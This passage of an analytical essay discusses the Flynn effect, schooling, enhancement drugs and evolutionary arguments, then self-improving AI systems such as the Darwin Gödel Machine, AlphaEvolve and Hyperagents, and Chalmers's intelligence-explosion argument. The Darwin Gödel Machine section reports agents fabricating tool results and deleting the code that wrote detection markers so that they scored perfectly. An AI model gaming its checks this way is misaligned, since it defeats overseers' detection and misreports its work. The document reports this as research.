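Comparing brothers can't show whether ability fell or the test became outdated. Young people now rarely do arithmetic on paper, and a vocabulary test that an army has used for decades contains words they seldom meet. A recent study of the Norwegian test attributes the changes more to such shifts in the test's properties and to people becoming more specialised than to changes in intelligence.

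Other recent data show scores rising on some skills and falling on others. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported in 2023 that American adults' scores on an online test fell between 2006 and 2018 for verbal reasoning, matrix puzzles and number series, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* studied Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers from 1992 to 2016. Their verbal fluency scores rose by 0.32 points a year, while their verbal analogy scores fell by 0.30. Neither study can settle what happened in the general population, because the Americans chose to take the test and the Austrians had passed a demanding selection process.

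### What a year of school adds

Unlike the general rise in scores, schooling is a specific intervention that researchers can study through natural experiments. In a 2018 meta-analysis of such studies, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. They estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, depending on the method.

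Studies of school-entry dates gave the highest figure, 5.2 points. Children born a few weeks apart can start school a year apart if their birthdays fall on either side of a cut-off, so researchers can separate the effect of schooling from that of age. Studies of reforms that kept pupils at school longer gave 2.1 points. Studies that compared the later scores of people who had the same score early in life but different amounts of education gave 1.2 points.

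These gains can't simply be multiplied by the number of years at school. At 5.2 points a year, twelve years would add more than 60 points. The entry-date studies measure the effect of an extra year when school is new to a child, and they compare children who are still at school, so the later starters may yet catch up.

One of the best-known reforms took place in Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change at different times, in an essentially random order, so researchers could compare more than 100,000 young men by the schooling rules where they grew up. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of schooling raised scores at age 19 by about 3.7 points.

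The lowest of the three figures is the least secure. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* treats it as an estimate for higher education and argues it may be too high, because an early test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose people who will go to university have a true average of 110 and everyone else 100, and a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is measurement error. If one person from each group scores 105, the best estimate of each person's true ability is a fifth of the way back towards their group's average, which is 106 for the future student and 104 for the other person. That 2-point gap existed before university, but on a later test it would look like an effect of studying. Spread over four years, it would account for 0.5 of the 1.2 points per year.

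A separate estimate, from genetic data, agrees with the one from school reforms. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment and found a gain in intelligence of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. But the method has to separate the variants' effect through schooling from their direct effect on intelligence, which is difficult when many variants influence both.

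It is less clear which abilities improve. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. In the best-fitting model, education improved particular skills directly but did not raise g. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling could also improve reasoning, by teaching useful strategies or stimulating changes in the brain, although its main purpose is to teach knowledge and procedures. A specific skill, such as handling percentages, is useful even if g does not rise, but it helps only with tasks that use it, so the distinction matters for raising intelligence repeatedly.

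### Drugs, brain training and implants

Drugs improve healthy adults' cognitive performance only slightly. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined placebo-controlled trials of single doses. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects of about 0.4 on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, a drug against sleepiness, improved it by 0.12. The researchers found no reliable benefit from amphetamine. An effect of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, but only on laboratory tests of memory and attention while the drug is active.

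Drugs can make people try harder without making them think better. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave volunteers the same three drugs or a placebo, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fitted within a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer and tried more combinations, but their solutions were worse on average. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The study was small, but its task resembles real problem-solving more than a test of reaction time or recall does.

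Brain training improves performance on the trained task and similar tasks. Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, seemed a promising target because people with more of it tend to reason better. But Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 publications in 2016 and found that people who trained it gained almost nothing in non-verbal reasoning, about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with people who did some other activity. Training had looked more effective in comparisons with people who did nothing, probably because people who train expect to improve. In 2019, Giovanni Sala and colleagues reviewed meta-analyses and also estimated the effect on skills unlike those trained at about zero.

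Brain implants have restored lost functions but haven't made healthy people more intelligent. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with up to 97 per cent accuracy. He managed about 32 words a minute, a great gain for him but only around a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. Other implants let paralysed people move a cursor. The closest result to enhancement came in 2018, when researchers stimulated the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, in epilepsy patients and improved their scores on memory tests by about a third. Many such patients have damaged memories, so the stimulation may also have been restoring a lost function. A paralysed person may reasonably accept the risks of surgery, but a healthy person would need a much larger benefit than anyone has demonstrated.

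### Why evolution hasn't already done it

These modest results fit an argument about what simple interventions can achieve. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) pose the evolutionary optimality challenge to any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If a slight change in brain chemistry made people cleverer with no drawbacks, a mutation with the same effect should have spread long ago. Either the change has a hidden drawback or there is some reason it did not evolve.

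They discuss three kinds of reason. One is that the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. A newborn's brain uses about 60 per cent of its energy, so a longer period of brain growth would once have been dangerous when food ran short. Where food is plentiful, it might now be worthwhile. Attention is another example. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest that stimulants shift the mind towards sustained focus and away from awareness of its surroundings. That shift would have been dangerous for a hunter who needed to notice a leopard, but it isn't for an accountant.

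Another reason is that people value things that don't increase the number of their descendants. Contraception is the clearest case, since natural selection would never favour an easy way to switch off fertility. Greater mathematical ability might also be valuable to its owner but of little use in raising children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who relies on this answer should be able to name the way an intervention would probably reduce reproduction, and be willing to accept it. If they can't identify one, the intervention may have a harmful effect that nobody has thought of.

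Evolution also can't make some things, such as silicon chips, and can't make others quickly. Even useful genetic variants spread slowly, so only some people have so far evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Lactase pills let many others digest it.

For most of the interventions that have raised test scores, it is easy to explain why evolution had not already provided the benefit. Lead in petrol was a new poison, so removing it required no improvement on the brain's design. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, too recent for evolution to have equipped children to read without lessons. Methylphenidate's benefit can also be explained if the drug really does trade awareness for focus. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about modafinil and caffeine, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy, and a drug that replaces sleep might interfere with them.

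A proposed enhancement is more plausible if we can explain why evolution hasn't already produced the same benefit. General brain training does badly on this test. Our ancestors constantly practised tracking animals, people and places, so if a few weeks of mental exercise could raise general ability, ordinary life should already have done it. Implants pass because evolution could not produce electronics. Embryo selection may pass in places such as Iceland, where people with higher genetic scores for education have fewer children.

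Passing the challenge only removes one reason to doubt an intervention. It doesn't show that the intervention works or how large the effect would be, and Bostrom and Sandberg recommend the challenge as a supplement to clinical trials. People can also easily invent plausible stories about life on the savannah. Bostrom and Sandberg partly address this by advising caution when nobody understands why a trait evolved, and by asking people with several conflicting explanations to consider what each would imply. The challenge is still better at explaining why large gains with few drawbacks are rare than at predicting which small gains are real.

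### Why the gains level off

An intervention that corrects a shortage or removes a poison can do so only once. When a child's blood contains almost no lead, reducing it further brings almost no benefit, and extra food doesn't make a well-fed child more intelligent. Pietschnig and Voracek note that even guessing on multiple-choice questions, which probably raised some scores, has a ceiling. Stimulants also have a ceiling, because higher doses eventually cause agitation and sleeplessness instead of improving concentration. Schooling can be extended, but each extra year delays work and family life, and the estimated gains are smaller at later stages.

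A century of rising scores could still come from many improvements with limited effects, if they overlap. Suppose better food raises scores for 30 years, longer schooling for the next 40 and cleaner air for 30 after that. The total would climb fairly steadily even though each cause levelled off. Countries also began at different times. King's College London's *Intelligence test meta analysis supports Flynn effect* reports faster gains in low-income countries, where many children still lacked things that richer countries had long provided. If this explanation is right, scores should flatten as countries run out of such improvements. That is roughly what happened in the Nordic countries, but it doesn't explain why scores there then fell.

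### Would cleverer people produce better enhancement?

Each gain in test scores could have helped to produce the next. Pietschnig and Voracek describe a possible loop in which education raises intelligence, more capable workers make a country richer, and the country spends some of the money on education. Scores rose faster where income per person grew faster, except on tests of fluid intelligence, but it is unclear which caused the other. They also discuss social multipliers, in which a person who reasons a little better may seek out more demanding work and conversation, which stimulates other people. These loops can operate within a generation, but they weren't strong enough to stop the gains from slowing after the 1970s.

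Research on enhancement itself is a much slower loop. A child who starts at a better school at five might begin a research career at 28 and have a tested improvement ready at 40. The first to benefit are the children who start school that year, so one round takes about 35 years, and fewer than three rounds fit in a century.

A small gain in the average could still greatly increase the number of very high scorers. On the bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If the average rose by 3 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 390 would score above 145 on the same scale, nearly twice as many. If research depends heavily on such people, modest gains for everyone could speed it up considerably.

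The Flynn effect tests this reasoning. After a rise of 30 points, about one person in six would score above the level that one in 740 reached at the start, an increase of more than a hundredfold. Flynn pointed out in 1987 that such gains should have brought a cultural renaissance too obvious to miss. Other researchers have cited younger chess champions and growing numbers of patents and scientific papers as signs of a real rise in ability. But there are far more paid researchers than in 1909, with better equipment and a much larger body of work to build on, so these figures don't isolate the effect of intelligence. Either the abilities that matter most for research rose much less than test scores, or discoveries became harder to make, or both.

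Working scientists could take a drug, so there would be no need to wait for children to grow up. Suppose a safe drug made every researcher 5 per cent more productive, and a better one would otherwise take 12 years to develop. The first drug would shorten that work by about seven months. If every later drug added another 5 per cent, productivity would grow by only about 0.4 per cent a year. No existing drug has been shown to raise productivity in actual research by even 5 per cent. Clinical trials would also limit the speed of improvement, because even much cleverer researchers would have to wait several years to see whether a drug caused long-term harm.

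## Programs that improve programs: selection and directed change in one system

Engineers can change a program and test the new version within hours, whereas a school reform or a drug trial takes years. They can also try selection and directed change on the same task and compare the results, which is much harder to do with brains.

### Blind variation and gradient descent

An evolutionary algorithm is selection run on a computer. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used one to design neural networks that recognise what is in a photograph. A neural network passes its input through a series of operations that depend on adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the choice of operations and the connections between them.

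The algorithm started with 100 random architectures, trained a network for each and measured its accuracy. In each round it drew 25 networks at random and picked the most accurate as the parent. It copied the parent's architecture with one random change, such as swapping an operation or moving a connection, then trained and tested the new network and added it to the population. To make room it removed the oldest network, even if that was one of the best, which kept the search from settling too early on a few designs. The variation is blind, because the parent's mistakes don't influence which change the algorithm tries.

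Gradient descent, the usual method for setting the weights, is directed. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error, and by how much, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The calculation takes only a few times as long as running the network once, however many weights there are. Testing the weights one at a time would take a million trials for a million weights.

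Changing all the weights at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the error forms a round bowl, with the best setting at the bottom. The gradient points to the bottom, but nearly every random direction runs almost sideways along the wall. With n weights, moving the best possible distance along a random line removes on average 1/n of the remaining error. For a million weights, halving the error would take about 700,000 such steps. Real error surfaces are much less regular, and gradient descent needs many steps on them too, but the disadvantage of random changes still grows with the number of weights.

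Gradient descent works only where a small change in a setting produces a small change in the error. Many design choices, such as which of two operations to use or how to word a line of code, have no halfway point. Real and colleagues therefore used evolution to choose the architecture and gradient descent to set the weights, which numbered about three million in the final networks.

They also compared evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a second network proposes architectures and learns from the accuracy of each one. They ran each method five times under the same conditions. Each run tested 20,000 networks, which took 450 graphics processors (GPUs) about a week. Evolution found good networks soonest, but by the end reinforcement learning had reached similar accuracy, and both had beaten random search. The evolved networks also needed less computing power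 to run. But the advantage over random search can be small. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), which used the same set of possible designs, reinforcement learning beat random search by little more than one percentage point. Much of the accuracy probably came from people's choice of a set in which even random designs performed well.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, applied gradient descent to the architecture as well. Their network ran all the candidate operations at once and mixed the results in adjustable proportions. Gradient descent tuned the proportions, and the researchers then kept the operations with the largest proportions. The search took about 4 GPU days, according to *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compared with 3,150 for evolution. The resulting network misclassified 2.76 per cent of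 the test images, compared with 2.55 per cent for the best evolved network.

That is almost 800 times less computing for a slightly worse result. The evolutionary search trained every candidate from scratch. Liu and colleagues also list ENAS, a reinforcement learning method that reused weights from one candidate to the next and needed only half a GPU day. Much of the saving therefore came from reducing the computing each trial needed, rather than from using the gradient.

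### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model can propose changes to code, which has no gradient for gradient descent to follow. The model can't calculate an exact direction of improvement, but it can use a record of what went wrong to suggest a repair, so its proposals aren't random.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent, which is a language model in a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites its own scaffold, but the language model stays fixed.

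In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, usually 50 more. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

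The benchmark score affects how often an agent becomes a parent. The chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth. After four working children its weight falls to 0.1, so the search shifts toward other promising agents but can still pick weak ones.

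Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while a smaller model, o3-mini, attempted the Polyglot tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that the best agent solved on the part of each benchmark that guided the search.

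| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The improvements were ordinary engineering. One let the agent replace an exact passage of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Another had it make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose among them. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two rounds ran at a time, and each took roughly eight hours. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing probably used most of the budget.

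The last three rows are ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to find out what it contributes. In the version without an archive, each round modified the latest working agent. One bad change handicapped every later round, and the score barely rose on SWE-bench and didn't rise at all on Polyglot. These agents were still rewriting themselves, so self-modification without selection produced almost no improvement.

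In the version without self-modification, the starting agent wrote every change, while the archive and the choice of parents worked as before. This version still achieved about three fifths of the full system's gain, with 19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot. The remaining 11 and 10 points are a rough estimate of how much the feedback added. Another sign of feedback is that 51 per cent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent in the version without self-modification.

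The comparison used to estimate feedback holds the number of rounds constant but not the money spent, which weakens the estimate. The full run on SWE-bench cost more than twice as much as the run without self-modification, which cost about $10,000. With the same budget, the run without self-modification could have continued for twice as long, although its gains had already tapered off. Better agents also cost more to run, so each later round is more expensive, much as larger brains left the guppy breeders with fewer offspring to choose from.

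Always choosing the highest scorer as the parent also lowered the score by about ten points. The best agent on SWE-bench came from a line whose scores had dipped twice, and a search that built only on the current highest scorer would probably have abandoned that line. In breeding, very strong selection also reduces long-run gains.

### How far the gains carry over, and how agents game the test

When a search selects the highest scorer from dozens of agents, part of that agent's score is luck. The starting agent solved about 14 per cent of the Polyglot tasks in both the 50-task sample and the full benchmark, so the sample wasn't unusually easy. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the sample but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, so almost a third of its apparent gain over the starting agent disappeared on the larger test.

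Some of the remaining improvement carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

The results with other language models are just as uneven. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks in the starting scaffold and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. On Polyglot, the same model's score rose only from 35.6 per cent in the starting scaffold to 36.8 per cent in the scaffold evolved on that benchmark. The SWE-bench results reasonably support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot hardly does.

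On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its score from 14.2 to 32.0 per cent, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification to the scaffold produced. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model brought no gain without the better scaffold. Whether the model or the scaffold limits performance evidently depends on the task.

Agents can also raise a score without getting better at the task. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 could read the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposed an improvement, so it might have suggested code with the answers built in. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no built-in answers, and the gains on other tasks are also evidence against this explanation.

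The researchers did find gaming in a separate experiment. Claude sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result without running anything, and the researchers set the system to eliminate these fabrications. The scaffold placed a marker in the record whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 with changes such as deleting invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This disabled the detection method without fixing the underlying problem.

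The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that the agents gamed the test more often when they could see the code. An evolutionary search keeps changes that raise the score, and disabling a detector may take fewer changes than solving the problem. A high score after a few rounds can therefore mean that the test no longer measures whether the problem was solved.

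### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that applies the same combination to algorithms instead of agents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any proposed solution. Language models then rewrite some of the better programs in the population, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

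One of AlphaEvolve's early tasks was to find ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, using as few individual multiplications as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it tried 54 sizes, matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly.

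AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite itself, so finding a better matrix algorithm doesn't normally help it find the next one. The exception is an algorithm used to train its language model. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one matrix operation by an average of 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1 per cent. This creates a feedback loop, because faster training can bring a better Gemini sooner, and a better Gemini can propose better programs.

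The loop is weak so far. A 1 per cent saving on a three-month training run is less than a day. A 23 per cent speed-up shortens an operation by about 19 per cent, so the operation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. To keep shortening the training, AlphaEvolve has to keep finding other parts to improve. If each round cut the training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take about 70 rounds.

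Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, describes a larger role. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, and one of the system's circuit designs is going into the next generation. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, while earlier work had taken people months. These are the company's own claims, and it doesn't report how many attempts failed or how much the chip design improved. Improvements to chips also take much longer to feed back into AI training than improvements to software, because Google has to manufacture and install the chips before it can train anything on them.

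A short search can also depend on long preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Counting only the hours of computing therefore underestimates how long such a round takes. The preparation may be reusable, which would make later rounds on similar problems much shorter.

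*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that uses evolution to improve another search method. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrites an optimisation program, which then runs for about five hours on one GPU and produces an upper limit on the exponent. Each new program starts from the best numerical solution its parent found, so it inherits the parent's results as well as its code, unlike a guppy, which isn't born knowing the mazes its mother learned. The researchers then recomputed the final limit in exact arithmetic to rule out a false improvement caused by rounding error, and most benchmarks for coding agents have no comparable safeguard.

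The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. All three are evolutionary systems built around language models, so how they organise the search evidently affects the result.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

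Several newer systems change how the search chooses parents or what information it uses. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, surveyed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by its descendants' performance instead of its own score, much as cattle breeders rate a bull by his daughters' milk. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before proposing a change, whereas earlier systems typically looked at one agent's failure. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, rewrites its tools while working on a problem, so a round no longer has to wait for a full benchmark test.

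Another system, Dream-RSI, tries out search strategies on recordings of earlier runs. This should use far fewer resources than new experiments, but *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that replaying a finite record adds no independent information. A strategy that does well on old recordings still has to be tested on new tasks.

Jenny Zhang, who co-led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since worked on a limitation in its design. People had written o1's instructions for diagnosing failures, which were specific to coding, and the system couldn't change them. An agent that gets better at coding usually gets better at rewriting its own code, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers might not.

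*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both parts. In coding it did about as well as its predecessor, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark in 80 rounds. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, reaching 71 per cent accuracy after 100 rounds. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance.

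The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents so that only the task agents could improve. After 50 rounds, typical accuracy was 63 per cent, whereas with the original meta agent it had typically stayed at zero. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 62 per cent, and transferring only the task agent gave 10 per cent.

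This is good evidence that the improvement procedure itself improved and that the benefit carried over to another field. The meta agents had gained plausible improvements, including code that tracked scores across generations and a memory of which changes had worked. The size of the benefit is harder to interpret. The starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't grade mathematics. When the researchers transferred only the task agent, the range of uncertainty ran from zero to 56 per cent, which suggests that some runs fixed the format and scored much higher while others never fixed it. Part of the 63 points may therefore reflect how reliably a meta agent fixes the format.

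### Whether the gains grow from round to round

A better improvement procedure should make later rounds more productive. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting hyperagents continue to rewrite both parts of themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 64 per cent and those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience had clearly helped in the 50-round test, but the gap had nearly closed by the end of the longer run.

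If the gains were compounding strongly, we would expect the experienced group to pull further ahead. Zhang and colleagues note that progress gets harder at higher scores, which could hide an advantage. Starting from a good grader that people had built, their system raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. A test that left more room for improvement might separate the two groups, but the evidence so far supports a reusable head start rather than accelerating growth. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

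The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine are similarly mixed. Self-modification kept its scores rising after a version without self-modification had slowed down, so feedback increased the total gain. But the run lasted 80 rounds, which is too few to tell whether the gain per round would have held steady, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

The fixed language model may well be what holds these systems back. A scaffold can help a model use what it already knows, but it can't add much beyond what the model can understand or do. Hyperagents also worked on fixed sets of tasks, and in the main experiments they couldn't change how the system chose parents or scored agents. Giving agents control over the scoring would remove one limit, but the agent that deleted the markers suggests they might misuse it.

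The same kind of system could in principle rewrite the script that trains its language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves this for later work because training is so expensive. Training would also lengthen each round from about eight hours to months, so each round would have to improve capability far more to keep the same rate of progress.

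## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument implies that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to runaway improvement. Chalmers restated the argument as premises and a conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Programs that rewrite their own scaffolds have gained something from feedback, but none has shown runaway improvement.

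He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
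3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He thinks the most likely defeater is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to build successors.

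### The inference from evolution

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise partly with an argument from evolution. Selection produced human intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument can be read in two ways. Engineers might rerun evolution on a computer, or evolution's success might show that the problem is not extremely hard, in which case engineers will probably solve it by some other method.

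To estimate the computing power needed to rerun evolution, Shulman and Bostrom counted the neurons in nature. About 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each would have 10²⁴ neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of their activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. (Their inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations a second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, another century would add about 15 powers of ten, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range.

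Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection's power goes into the contest between parasites and immune systems, and selection favours intelligence only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so their calculation can't be used to predict when rerunning evolution would become feasible.

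The argument from the difficulty of the problem has a different weakness, which is that our existence doesn't by itself show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to notice.

How damaging this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a creator tosses a coin and makes ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails. You are one of those people and know nothing else. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Your existence is then no evidence of how the coin landed, since somebody would be in your position either way. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities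 that contain more observers, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

The self-indication assumption almost eliminates the objection. Under this assumption, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who allows even a small chance that there are infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain that there are.

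Under the self-sampling assumption, we need evidence that doesn't come only from our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants separately developed impressive abilities. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't have required extraordinary luck, unless the luck lay in something they all inherited. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level reasoning.

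The timing of evolution is also evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence evolved on Earth about 80 per cent of the way through the planet's habitable period, so among planets where intelligence evolves, a share of 0.8ⁿ would have it at least that early. That share is 21 per cent for seven steps but only about 1 per cent for twenty, so a long series of hard steps is unlikely. The model also implies that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

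The timing also suggests that intelligence does not evolve very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. One or two steps could still have been extremely improbable, but a hard step such as the origin of life is no obstacle to engineers, who don't have to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the inference from evolution but does not defeat it, which seems right. However, the inference supports only the equivalence premise, because evolution has never produced anything far more intelligent than a human.

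### Extendible methods

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how engineers produce AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition, so the only open question is whether the method will be extendible.

Chalmers says that ordinary reproduction, the standard method of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. He points out that having better sex doesn't make the resulting children geniuses, but allows that genetic engineering might make the method extendible. Embryo selection already extends it a little, but it adds only a few IQ points, and selecting again takes another generation.

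Copying a human brain in software has the same limitation, because improving the copy's accuracy only makes it more like the original. Such copies could still speed up the search for a better method by running on faster hardware or by helping researchers understand the brain. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible because engineers soon find ways to improve almost any program.

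The word "easily" in the definition carries an unstated assumption about the resources needed for improvement. A training method that needs ten times the computing power to produce slightly better systems is extendible in a sense, but it might not produce a system more intelligent than any human within decades. The extension premise requires a method that can keep improving systems to that point with a feasible amount of resources.

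Human intelligence might also be close to an upper limit, or on a local peak where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers doubts that it is close to a limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached one. Designers can also escape a local peak by jumping to a quite different design, whereas evolution has to move in small steps. The brain's hardware also supports Chalmers's view. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, which leaves a lot of room for faster thinking, though it would not necessarily be better.

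### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's argument. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent by some amount than its creator, AI₀, which may be a human or a machine. If AI₁ is also a correspondingly better designer, it can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least as much, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on. The sequence depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers states as the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

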